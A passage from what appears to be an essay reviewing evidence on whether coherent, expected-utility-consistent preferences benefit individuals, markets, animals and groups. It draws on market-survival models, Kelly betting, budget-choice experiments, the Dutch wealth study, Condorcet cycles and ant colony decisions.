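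A 2008 model by the economist Scott Condie, which the survey describes, comes closer to testing coherence. Some of its traders dislike unknown odds, like the people who prefer to bet on red in Ellsberg's urn. They consider a set of probabilities and judge each portfolio by the worst of them. If total output is uncertain and the true probabilities lie well inside that set, these traders can't survive against expected utility maximisers with correct beliefs. They either avoid risk, leaving others to collect the reward for bearing it, or take risks and behave like expected utility maximisers who are too pessimistic. If total output is certain, they can survive but don't affect prices.

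This contest isn't quite fair, since only the cautious traders' opponents know the true probabilities. The results also depend on the kind of caution. According to *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024), Guerdjikova and Sciubba showed in 2015 that traders survive among expected utility maximisers if their aversion to unknown odds declines as they become better off. Beker and Chen found in 2023 that traders with this kind of aversion can survive with any belief that rules nothing out, provided there is enough uncertainty.

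### Two coherent gamblers

An agent's goal can matter far more than its coherence. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake any part of her money on an even-money bet that she wins 60% of the time. If she wants to maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything each time, because every dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 6.2 times what she started with. But she loses everything unless she wins all ten, so her probability of ruin is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%.

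A second gambler maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she stakes a fraction f of it, the logarithm grows each round by an average of

G(f) = 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f)

G(f) is largest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so she stakes f = 0.2, or 20% of her wealth. G(0.2) is about 0.02, so her wealth typically grows by about 2% a round. Economists call this way of choosing a stake the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

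| Stake each round | Expected wealth after ten rounds, from $100 | Wealth after six wins and four losses, the likeliest result | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $148 | $122 | +2.0% |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | Ruin |

Both gamblers satisfy all four axioms. The first accepts almost certain ruin for a small chance of multiplying her money by 1,024, much like the rescuer who tries to save a thousand people at once. Her expected wealth is higher than the second gambler's, but she does worse by almost any other measure.

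A third gambler might stake a fifth of her money out of habit, without any settled preferences about risk, and she would do exactly as well as the second. Blume and Easley find the same in markets, where expected utility maximisers whose portfolios don't maximise the growth of their wealth can lose everything to traders whose rules don't follow from any rational preferences. Their survey also describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner, in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely eventually fail, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

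The example of the gambler who stakes everything also helps explain a dispute about traders who misjudge risk. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) modelled "noise traders" who misjudge how much returns vary. These traders take on too much risk and earn higher expected returns than rational investors. De Long and colleagues concluded that noise traders can dominate the market, eventually holding a large share of its wealth with a probability close to one.

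Blume and Easley reject this. The model assumes that noise traders don't affect prices, so they aren't trading with the rational investors, who might otherwise profit from their mistakes. They also think it is wrong to treat the noise traders as an infinitely large group. Suppose a thousand gamblers start with $100 each and repeatedly stake everything on separate double-or-nothing bets, with a 60% chance of winning each one. After ten rounds, about six of them will have any money left, but those six will have $102,400 each, making the group about six times richer than when it started. After twenty rounds, there is a 96% chance that nobody has anything. An infinite group would always have some winners left and would keep getting richer. Any real group eventually goes broke, although a larger one takes longer.

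The objection is convincing over the long run. But observers may see only ten rounds, and in that time the reckless group can look very successful. The noise traders' flaw is again a mistaken belief, which is compatible with perfectly coherent preferences.

### Foraging animals and noisy comparisons

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal that maximises its fitness can choose intransitively, even though it is maximising a single quantity. Its best choice depends on its energy reserves, and its reserves depend on which options it keeps meeting.

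To illustrate the mechanism with a simpler case than theirs, suppose a bird needs to avoid both starvation and hawks, and has three places to spend the day.

- In the thicket there are no hawks and no food, so it uses up two units of its reserves.
- In the poor meadow it gains one unit, but hawks hunt there.
- In the rich meadow it gains three units, and there are slightly fewer hawks than in the poor meadow.

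If the bird has only the thicket and the poor meadow, it needs two days of feeding for each day of hiding, so it chooses the poor meadow two-thirds of the time. If it has the thicket and the rich meadow, two days of feeding are enough for three days of hiding, so it chooses the thicket 60% of the time. Between the two meadows it always chooses the rich one. An observer who counts its choices will conclude that the bird prefers the poor meadow to the thicket, the thicket to the rich meadow, and the rich meadow to the poor one.

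Yet the bird is doing as well as it can at staying alive. Its choices, like those of Sen's guest, look inconsistent only if we ignore the circumstances, in this case the bird's hunger. A trader could not money-pump the bird, because it would refuse any move that made it less likely to survive. So the example doesn't show that incoherent preferences are useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a stronger result by von Widekind (2008) that preferences violating expected utility theory can be evolutionarily stable.

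Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues argued in 2016 that a decision rule that produces intransitive choices can earn more than one that doesn't. They studied decisions in which a person sees a series of values for each option and must choose the option with the higher total. In their model, the person gives less weight to whichever value is lower at each moment.

Suppose she compares restaurants by how much she enjoyed three visits to each. The first restaurant scored 1, 2 and 3, the second 2, 3 and 1, and the third 3, 1 and 2. Each totals 6. If she compares two restaurants visit by visit and gives half weight to the lower score each time, the second beats the first by 5.5 to 4.5, because it scored higher on two of the three visits. The third beats the second and the first beats the third by the same margin.

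The rule helps because it exaggerates differences. Suppose one restaurant scored 6, 5 and 4 and another scored 5, 4 and 5, so the first is better by 15 to 14. After she adds up the scores, a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 enters the comparison. If she weights all scores equally, she picks the better restaurant 69% of the time. If she gives half weight to the lower score in each pair, the difference grows from 1 to 3.5, and she picks the better restaurant 96% of the time.

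The rule does worse when the better option wins one comparison by a lot and narrowly loses the others. With scores of 9, 4 and 4 against 5, 5 and 5, it lowers her chance of choosing correctly from 84% to 60%. But a better option usually wins most of the comparisons, and Tsetsos and colleagues found that the rule increased rewards overall when the error came late in the process. If the errors come earlier, while she is taking in each score, the rule magnifies them too and loses its advantage.

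In this case, an incoherent agent outperforms a coherent one with the same limitations. An agent that could compare the totals without error would outperform both, and its choices would be transitive. The rule therefore helps agents that can't get rid of the noise, but a machine that adds reliably would not need it.

### The cost of working out what is best

Limited computing power affects machines as well as people. Suppose a driver has twenty deliveries and wants the shortest route. She could make them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years. Cleverer methods can handle twenty stops quickly, but with every known method that always finds the shortest route, the work grows steeply as stops are added.

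An ideal expected utility maximiser faces a much larger problem of this kind. According to Levine, a serious drawback of the classical picture is that the agent must make an exact update to its beliefs after each observation, which takes a lot of computation, and then find the best course of action among exponentially many possible futures. If it has ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, it must compare 10²⁰ sequences, even before it considers how its plans should depend on what it learns.

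Some goals are easy to maximise. If the value of each item in a shopping basket doesn't depend on the others, a shopper can decide on each one separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that agents with certain simple utility functions can choose quickly and fully rationally, while for a large class of other functions no agent can tractably make choices that comply with the axioms. An agent with one of these harder utility functions can either approximate its goal and accept some inconsistency, or satisfy the axioms and give up on even approximating its goal.

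The driver faces a version of this choice. She could visit her customers in alphabetical order. That rule is consistent and easy to describe as maximising something, but it wastes a lot of fuel. Or she could sketch a few routes and take the shortest. She might then choose different routes on two days with identical deliveries, but she would usually get home much sooner.

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that an advanced AI system may not need to behave like an expected utility maximiser to avoid exploitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on his argument that behaving like one can take considerable resources and bring only limited benefits. They conclude that maximising expected utility isn't always the best use of an agent's limited resources. Even if the money-pump arguments were sound, they argue, it would therefore be far from obvious that advanced machines would come to satisfy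 the axioms.

The benefit of fixing an inconsistency depends on how often it causes a loss. If the coffee drinker loses three cents to a trader once a year, spending an hour worth $20 to sort out her tastes would take more than six hundred years to pay off. A company whose software loses three cents on each of a million trades a day would recover the cost of an expensive repair within weeks. A software developer can also fix an inconsistency once and copy the fix to every machine.

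A defender of coherence can reply that all of this supports approximate coherence. An agent that can't remove every inconsistency can still look for the most harmful ones. The traders who might exploit it also have limited computing power, so it doesn't need to be safe from an exploiter who can find every flaw.

Levine describes a theory called logical induction that makes this precise for beliefs. A reasoner sets prices on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, as if they were shares that pay out when the statement turns out to be true. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader who works within a reasonable time limit and risks a bounded amount can make unlimited profits from those prices. The prices may contradict one another for a while, but such a trader can't exploit the contradictions forever. A reasoner can meet this standard and still lose a good deal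 of money along the way. The theory concerns beliefs about mathematics, so it doesn't show that preferences can meet a similar standard.

The reply is reasonable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for something like it, since they favour studying agents by how well they use limited resources. They also note that the objection would no longer hold if the hard problems had fast solutions, or if machines had enough computing power to solve every problem that matters in practice. But an agent can come close to satisfying the axioms without coming close to its goal. The driver who goes in alphabetical order satisfies them completely, yet she would get home sooner if she gave up some of that consistency.

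## Consistent choice and life outcomes: experiments on individuals

Researchers have to measure how coherent real people are before they can ask whether coherence benefits them, whereas a modeller can choose how coherent each agent is. Economists usually measure people's coherence by looking at how they spend a budget when prices change.

### Measuring consistency from budget choices

A woman goes shopping twice and spends $10 each time. On the first trip, apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and she buys two apples and four loaves. On the second trip, apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and she buys four apples and two loaves.

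| | Two apples, four loaves | Four apples, two loaves |
|---|---|---|
| First trip (apples $1, loaves $2) | $10, bought | $8 |
| Second trip (apples $2, loaves $1) | $8 | $10, bought |

On each trip, she could have bought the basket she chose on the other trip and kept $2. If she prefers more to less, her choice on the first trip means she likes the first basket better, but her choice on the second means she likes the second basket better. No utility function that increases with food and money fits both choices.

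The consistency score, which economists call Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, measures how far we would have to shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. A score of 1 means no shrinking is needed. If we multiply both budgets by 0.9, she has $9 each time and could still have bought the other basket with money to spare. If we multiply them by 0.8, she has exactly enough for the other basket, $8, and might find the two baskets equally good. Her score is therefore 0.8, which can be read as a sign that her choices waste up to a fifth of her money.

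Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of budget choices contains no such contradiction, even across a long chain of baskets, some utility function fits all of them. Choices can still fail this test, despite Shah's proof that any behaviour maximises something, because the test defines outcomes in advance as amounts of particular goods.

The test covers completeness and transitivity but not independence, so someone who makes the Allais choices can still score 1. The score also depends on the worst contradictions, so one careless choice among many good ones can lower it a lot. An agent can also pass without reasoning. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worm picks its food as if it were maximising utility.

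### What a trader could take

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn the contradiction into a sum of money. A trader who knew the woman's habits could buy each basket when it cost $8 and sell it to her when it cost $10. If p₁ and p₂ are the prices on the two trips and x₁ and x₂ are the baskets she bought, the trader's profit as a share of her spending is

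[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (2 + 2)/20 = 20%

The two measures agree here, but they can differ on longer cycles. Echenique and colleagues construct a case with three purchases, given here in dollars. A man spends $10, $10 and $100 on three different baskets. On the first trip he buys the first basket when the second costs the same, and on the second trip he buys the second when the third costs the same. These choices imply that he likes the first basket at least as much as the third. Yet on the last trip he pays $100 for the third when the first costs $1. His consistency score is 1, because shrinking the budgets by any amount puts the equally priced baskets out of reach, and his choices then no longer conflict. The trader's profit would be $99, or 82.5% of the $120 the man spent.

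Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the grocery purchases of 494 households in an American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found that 396 of the households made contradictory choices at some point. The typical contradiction was worth about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Because of coupons, the recorded prices weren't always the ones people paid, and these errors could be large enough to account for all the contradictions. But the statistical test behind that finding rarely detects irrationality, so it is weak evidence that the shoppers were consistent.

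No one actually took the $12.80 from these households. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a "fictional character", and a real trader would have struggled to find the best trades. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that working out a household's average over all its cycles is computationally hard.

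Supermarket data are also a weak test of consistency, because shop prices don't vary in ways that reveal many contradictions. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets among foods at random, only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. An experimenter can choose prices that reveal more.

### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment and compares people's scores with their wealth. The 1,182 adults who completed it came from an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands.

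In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. Prices varied between rounds. For example, one round might offer 100 blue points, 50 red points, or any mixture in which one red point costs two blue ones. Each point was worth €0.25, and the computer chose one round at random to pay out. If it chose the round in this example, someone who had put everything in blue would get €25 or nothing, while someone who had put the same number of points in each account would get €8.33 for certain.

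The average score was 0.881, so people wasted about 12% of their budgets by this measure. Almost 23% of participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random. The simulated participants averaged 0.659 and all contradicted themselves, so luck does not explain the real participants' high scores. People with more education or income scored about 0.03 higher than those with less. Men scored 0.024 higher than women, and younger people scored about 0.05 higher than older people.

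A high score doesn't mean the choices were sensible. Someone who puts everything in the blue account every time scores 1, even though she often buys the more expensive points when the red ones would give her the same chance of a larger prize. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and recomputed the score. Anyone who gave fewer points to the cheaper account now contradicted herself, and the average score fell to 0.733.

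To compare consistency with wealth, the researchers used the consistency score of the person most involved in the household's finances. Wealth included savings, shares, property and debts, but not pensions. In the main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13) went with 18% more wealth. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15% and 19%. The median household with wealth data had €93,000, so 18% would be about €17,000.

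These comparisons control for household income, number of children, and the test-taker's age, sex, education, occupation and partnership status. Choi and colleagues then added further controls. If a hidden cause explained the link, controlling for variables related to that cause should weaken it. The 18% corresponds to a coefficient of 1.35 in the table.

| Control added | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
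|---|---|---|
| Education (already in the main analysis) | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| A more flexible effect of income | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Household income in 2004 and 2006 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Risk-taking in the experiment | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Attitude to investment risk, from a survey | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness, from a personality test | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Expected chance of living to 80 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

The starting figures differ partly because some information was available only for some households. None of the additions changes the coefficient much. The stricter score, which also penalises giving fewer points to the cheaper account, did not help predict wealth once the analysis included the ordinary score.

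Housing may explain part of the difference in wealth. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax law strongly favoured homeowners with mortgages. High scorers also kept a smaller share of their wealth in current and savings accounts, which pay little interest.

### Why the link may not be causal

The stable coefficients are good evidence that the factors Choi and colleagues could measure do not explain the link between consistency and wealth, but the researchers had little data on intelligence, the most obvious alternative explanation. The panel had no full intelligence test, though some members had taken a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for scores on this test weakened that link somewhat. A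 better test might weaken it further, since three questions measure ability crudely and many members had not taken the test.

None of the controls covers inheritance, which could matter if wealthy parents also raise children who are good at this sort of task. Differences in carefulness could also explain the link between consistency and wealth. Someone who clicks through an online survey without much thought will contradict herself in the experiment, and she may pay as little attention to her bank statements. Her carelessness would then reduce her wealth, but making her preferences more coherent wouldn't fix that. Wealth could also make people more consistent, since people with more money get more practice in weighing one use of it against another.

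It is also unclear how general a trait the score measures. About half of the participants had taken part in an earlier experiment that estimated how often each person chose at random rather than by preference. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.18. When both were in the analysis, each predicted wealth, but neither was significant at the 5% level. A general ability to choose well should affect both measures, so either both are noisy or they measure largely different things.

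Even if consistent choice made people wealthier, wealth is only one of the things people want. A couple who spend their money on travel while they are healthy may be achieving their goals, but they would look unsuccessful if judged only by their assets. The same is true of the accurate trader in Blume and Easley's model, who saves less than the optimist and falls behind him in wealth.

### Whether schooling raises consistency

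If something raises people's consistency from outside, we can see whether their lives improve as well. Two studies have tried this with schooling.

In 2012, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues, including Syngjoo Choi of the Dutch study, offered financial support to girls in randomly chosen classes at 33 secondary schools in Malawi. The support, worth about $70 per girl, covered a year's fees and a small stipend. Four years later, the girls divided money between risky options, and between earlier and later dates, in a set of exercises. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, summarises the results in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*.

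Girls who had been in ninth grade and got support were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam than girls who got no support. Their choices were also more consistent, by 3.3 points in the exercise about risk and 3.1 points in the one about time. Girls who had been in tenth grade did not improve at school or in the exercises. Schooling therefore probably raised the consistency scores, although the ninth graders also had a little more money. Changes in the girls' cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences accounted for only about a third of the effect.

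J-PAL reports no effects on later income or wealth. If the link measured by the Dutch coefficient were causal and also held in Malawi, a gain of 3.3 points would raise wealth by about 4.5%.

Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, found that raising the school-leaving age in England did not make people's choices more consistent. In 1972 the government raised the age from 15 to 16 for anyone born after 1 September 1957. Banks and colleagues compared 2,700 people born within three years of that date, who made 25 choices about risk for real money. The reform had raised the education, qualifications and income of the younger group, but they chose no more consistently than people who could leave at 15.

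The two studies need not conflict, because a small effect could have faded with time. The Malawian girls were tested within four years, while the English participants had left school decades earlier. The English result shows that schooling can raise income without a lasting rise in consistency. Neither study shows that greater consistency raised anyone's income.

### Looking for the costs of incoherence

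Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016, *How Bad Is Incoherence?*) searched the literature for evidence that inconsistency harms people. Among 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, they found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples in which incoherence made people less rich, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers pointed to ten studies, but only one deserved a closer look, and it involved hypothetical bets.

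More evidence exists on preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. A well-known experiment from 1971 offered these two bets:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1;
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Many people would rather play the first bet but ask a higher price for the second. The bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average, so this inconsistency costs them almost nothing unless a trader exploits it. Suppose a woman has $2 and would rather play a safe bet than a riskier one, but values the safe bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, which puts her $3 in debt. He then swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and no money.

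Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, Arkes and colleagues found four that tested whether people lost money through them. In the first experiment, a third of the choices were reversals at first. That share halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after the ninth. In the second, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In the third, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In the fourth, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but the average reversal cost them 39% less.

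So people can be money-pumped, but they soon stop it. This supports both the view that exploitation is rare and Grace's suggestion that losses push agents toward coherence. This effect seems to depend on people seeing the loss. In one experiment with real money but no trader, reversals were as common after six rounds as at the start. Few people get quick feedback on a mortgage or a pension, and most make only a handful of such decisions, so they may never learn that their choices conflict.

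People who give up reversals after losing money may only have learned not to trade with the person they lost it to, without coming to think their preferences were mistaken. Many people who understand the Allais problem still stand by their choices, and an attitude to risk is harder to give up than a price one has just made up.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have found none and failed to get the result published. The Dutch study provides the sort of evidence they were asking for, though it only shows a correlation. It also suggests a different kind of loss, since the low-scoring households had not met any trader. If their inconsistency made them poorer, it did so through many ordinary decisions that were slightly worse than they needed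 to be.

### Consistent but wrong

Consistent beliefs can also be badly mistaken. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. But the South African government held a similar view under Thabo Mbeki, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in drug treatment caused about 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it doesn't is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 100.9%, but would have approved the drugs.

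Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether people with consistent beliefs about a prostate cancer screening test also had accurate ones. They asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, how common the cancer is, how often the test is right and how likely a man is to have cancer if he tests positive. The first two answers imply the third by the rules of probability, so the researchers could check the answers against one another as well as against the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs also did not explain whether they had taken the test. These results are a reason not to assume that consistent people are well informed, although the study covered only one small group and one medical question, and it tested beliefs rather than preferences.

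Arkes and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson, who gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Participants who violated expected utility theory and changed their preferences over time earned more on average than those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

For example, people choose between $20 now and $25 in a month, and also between $20 in 12 months and $25 in 13 months.

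| | First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always impatient | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Impatient only about today | $20 | $25 | $45 |
| Always patient | $25 | $25 | $50 |

The person who is impatient only about today is inconsistent, yet she earns more than the person who is always impatient. Among consistent people, earnings depend on what they consistently prefer. If most of the consistent participants in an experiment are impatient or very cautious, the inconsistent ones can earn more on average. That wouldn't mean the impatient people had failed, since they may have preferred getting the money sooner to getting the extra $5.

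## How groups gain or lose coherence

Groups make many of the decisions in which a machine might compete with people, such as what a firm produces or how a central bank sets interest rates. We can infer little about a group's consistency from the consistency of its members. Three people with perfectly coherent preferences can form a committee with circular preferences. An ant colony can also choose consistently even if its ants choose inconsistently when alone.

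### Majority voting

Suppose three councillors can pay for a library, a swimming pool or a bus route, and rank them as follows.

| | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Pool | Bus route |
| Ben | Pool | Bus route | Library |
| Carla | Bus route | Library | Pool |

Ana, Ben and Carla each have a complete and transitive ranking of the library, the pool and the bus route. But Ana and Carla prefer the library to the pool, Ana and Ben prefer the pool to the bus route, and Ben and Carla prefer the bus route to the library. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

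A builder who charged a small fee for each change of plan could money-pump this council in the same way as the coffee drinker, as long as the councillors thought no further ahead than the next vote. If they started with the library, one majority would vote to switch to the bus route, another to switch from that to the pool, and a third to switch back to the library.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people wants a rule that turns its members' rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

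- It works for every combination of complete and transitive individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

The fourth condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries. Suppose each councillor gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. All three projects then tie with three points each. If Ben came to prefer the library to the bus route, the library would move ahead of the pool, even though nobody's preference between the library and the pool had changed. This rule never produces a cycle, but it violates the fourth condition because the choice between two projects depends on opinions about a third.

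*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) explains that Condorcet's cycle is one instance of the general problem Arrow identified. Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that any particular group will have this problem. If the three councillors had similar tastes, majority voting might give them coherent results for years.

### Judgments that contradict each other

Groups also have to agree on reasons. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges hearing a contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

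| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict the law they all accept. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a group's judgments on a set of logically linked questions must be complete and consistent, and must include whatever follows from them. "Aggregating Sets of Judgments: An Impossibility Result" (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no procedure can guarantee this if it accepts every combination of rational individual judgments, gives all members equal weight and treats all questions alike. Incoherent group judgments can therefore arise under many procedures besides majority voting.

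The conflicting votes can be months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A different majority may win each vote, so the party can end up with an inconsistent programme even if every member's own programme is consistent.

### What the remedies cost

A council can avoid voting in an endless cycle by fixing an agenda and stopping at the end of it. If the councillors vote first on the library against the pool, and then on the winner against the bus route, they will choose the bus route. If they start with the pool against the bus route, they will choose the library, and if they start with the bus route against the library, they will choose the pool. Whoever sets the agenda therefore decides the outcome, as long as everyone votes sincerely.

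Letting one person decide makes the group as coherent as that person, but the others lose their say. List and Pettit think something like this happens in many companies, where the directors have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent unless the shareholders revolt.

The judges could instead vote only on the premises and apply the law to the results. They would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three think he isn't. This method can even produce a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if he thinks that the danger is serious, the guard would work and he can bear the loss of pay. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work and the third can't spare the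 money, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each premise, so if they vote on the premises, they will buy the guard. The members also have to agree on which questions are the premises, and they may disagree about this.

A group can also avoid contradictions by accepting a claim only when a large majority supports it. With k linked questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes is enough. The contract case has three questions, so a claim would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three judges. They aren't unanimous on any question, so they would reach no findings. Like the would-be lawyer with a gap in her preferences, the court would be consistent but incomplete, which is a problem because a court has to give a verdict.

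A group's majority judgments are consistent if its members disagree in an orderly way. Suppose we can line them up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If there is an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it can't guarantee it.

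### Ant colonies

A group can also be more coherent than its members. When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants needs a new home, it has to choose among small cavities. *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) tested whether colonies let an inferior third option change their choice between two others, a mistake common among people and other animals. For example, a diner torn between a cheap, plain meal and an expensive, better one may choose the expensive one after seeing a worse meal at the same high price.

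Edwards and Pratt offered 26 ant colonies two nests, one with a darker interior and the other with a better entrance. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that the colonies split roughly equally between the two. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a nest that resembled the brighter of the two but was even brighter inside. If colonies made the usual mistake, the decoy should have made the nest it resembled more popular, but the decoys had no effect.

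Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared ant colonies with single ants. Isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after encountering an unattractive decoy, while colonies facing the same choice did not. Groups were already known to average out their members' random errors. This result is more surprising because the decoy biased the isolated ants in a particular direction, and combining many judgments with the same bias would not remove it.

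A decoy can bias an ant that compares nests, but the colony seems to avoid this bias because few of its ants make comparisons. Pratt told Scientist Live that most of them know of only one option. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model that reproduces colonies' choices. An ant that finds a nest either accepts it and recruits others, or rejects it and keeps searching. More ants accept the better nest, and their recruits bring further recruits, so the colony can settle on it without any ant comparing it with another.

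Colonies don't always choose better, however. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that colonies had no such advantage on easy tasks. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, single ants did better on them. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to single ants, since they normally share the work of choosing a nest with the rest of the colony.

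### Consistency in teams of people

*Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments and concludes that groups are less prone than individuals to biases and cognitive limitations. One example is a question about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85% of individuals got this wrong, but pairs made fewer mistakes and groups of three fewer still.

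Groups have no such advantage when tested against expected utility theory. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, gave pairs of people Allais choices like those with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. The pairs violated independence in much the same pattern as individuals. With one exception, there was also no sign that taking part in a pair made people more consistent as individuals.

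*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) helps explain why groups do better on some tests than on others. In its experiment, 156 students in Rotterdam chose between lotteries in three rounds. Most chose alone, then in groups of three, then alone again, while a control group chose alone throughout.

| | €35 | €30 | €10 | €5 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
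| Lottery A | 4 faces | 1 face | – | 3 faces | 12 faces |
| Lottery B | 5 faces | – | 2 faces | 1 face | 12 faces |

Lottery B is lottery A with the €30 prize raised to €35 and two of the €5 prizes raised to €10. B is therefore better, but someone who looks only at the list of prizes may prefer A. In problems like this, students under majority rule chose the better lottery 43% of the time alone, then 64% in groups and 62% alone again. The control group also improved, from 43% to 49% and then 56%, so some of the gain came from practice. Groups did better than the control group only when somebody pointed out why one lottery was better.

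No similar argument settles the Allais choices. In one version, the second choice reduced both chances by the same proportion. When students chose alone, 39% took the safe option first and the risky one second. That share rose to 56% under majority rule, then fell to 43%. Groups that had to be unanimous showed a similar rise. In the textbook version of Allais's problem, groups were about as consistent as individuals.

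Baillon and colleagues attribute the fall in consistency to the voting itself. Suppose one member takes the safe option both times, another takes the risky option both times, and a third makes the Allais choices (safe first, then risky). The safe option wins the first vote two to one, and the risky option wins the second by the same margin. The group violates independence, although two of its three members satisfy it, because a different majority wins each vote, as in the case of the three judges. If 30% of people are always safe, 30% are always risky and 40% make the Allais choices, then 57% of randomly formed groups of three will make the Allais choices.

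### What teams earn

These results don't show whether groups earn more. Choosing lottery A over B costs €0.75 on average, so groups that avoid this mistake should earn more. But a group can also gain by becoming less consistent. If it would have taken the safe option in both choices involving $1 million and $5 million, but now takes the risky option in the second, its expected winnings in that choice rise from $500,000 to $2.25 million.

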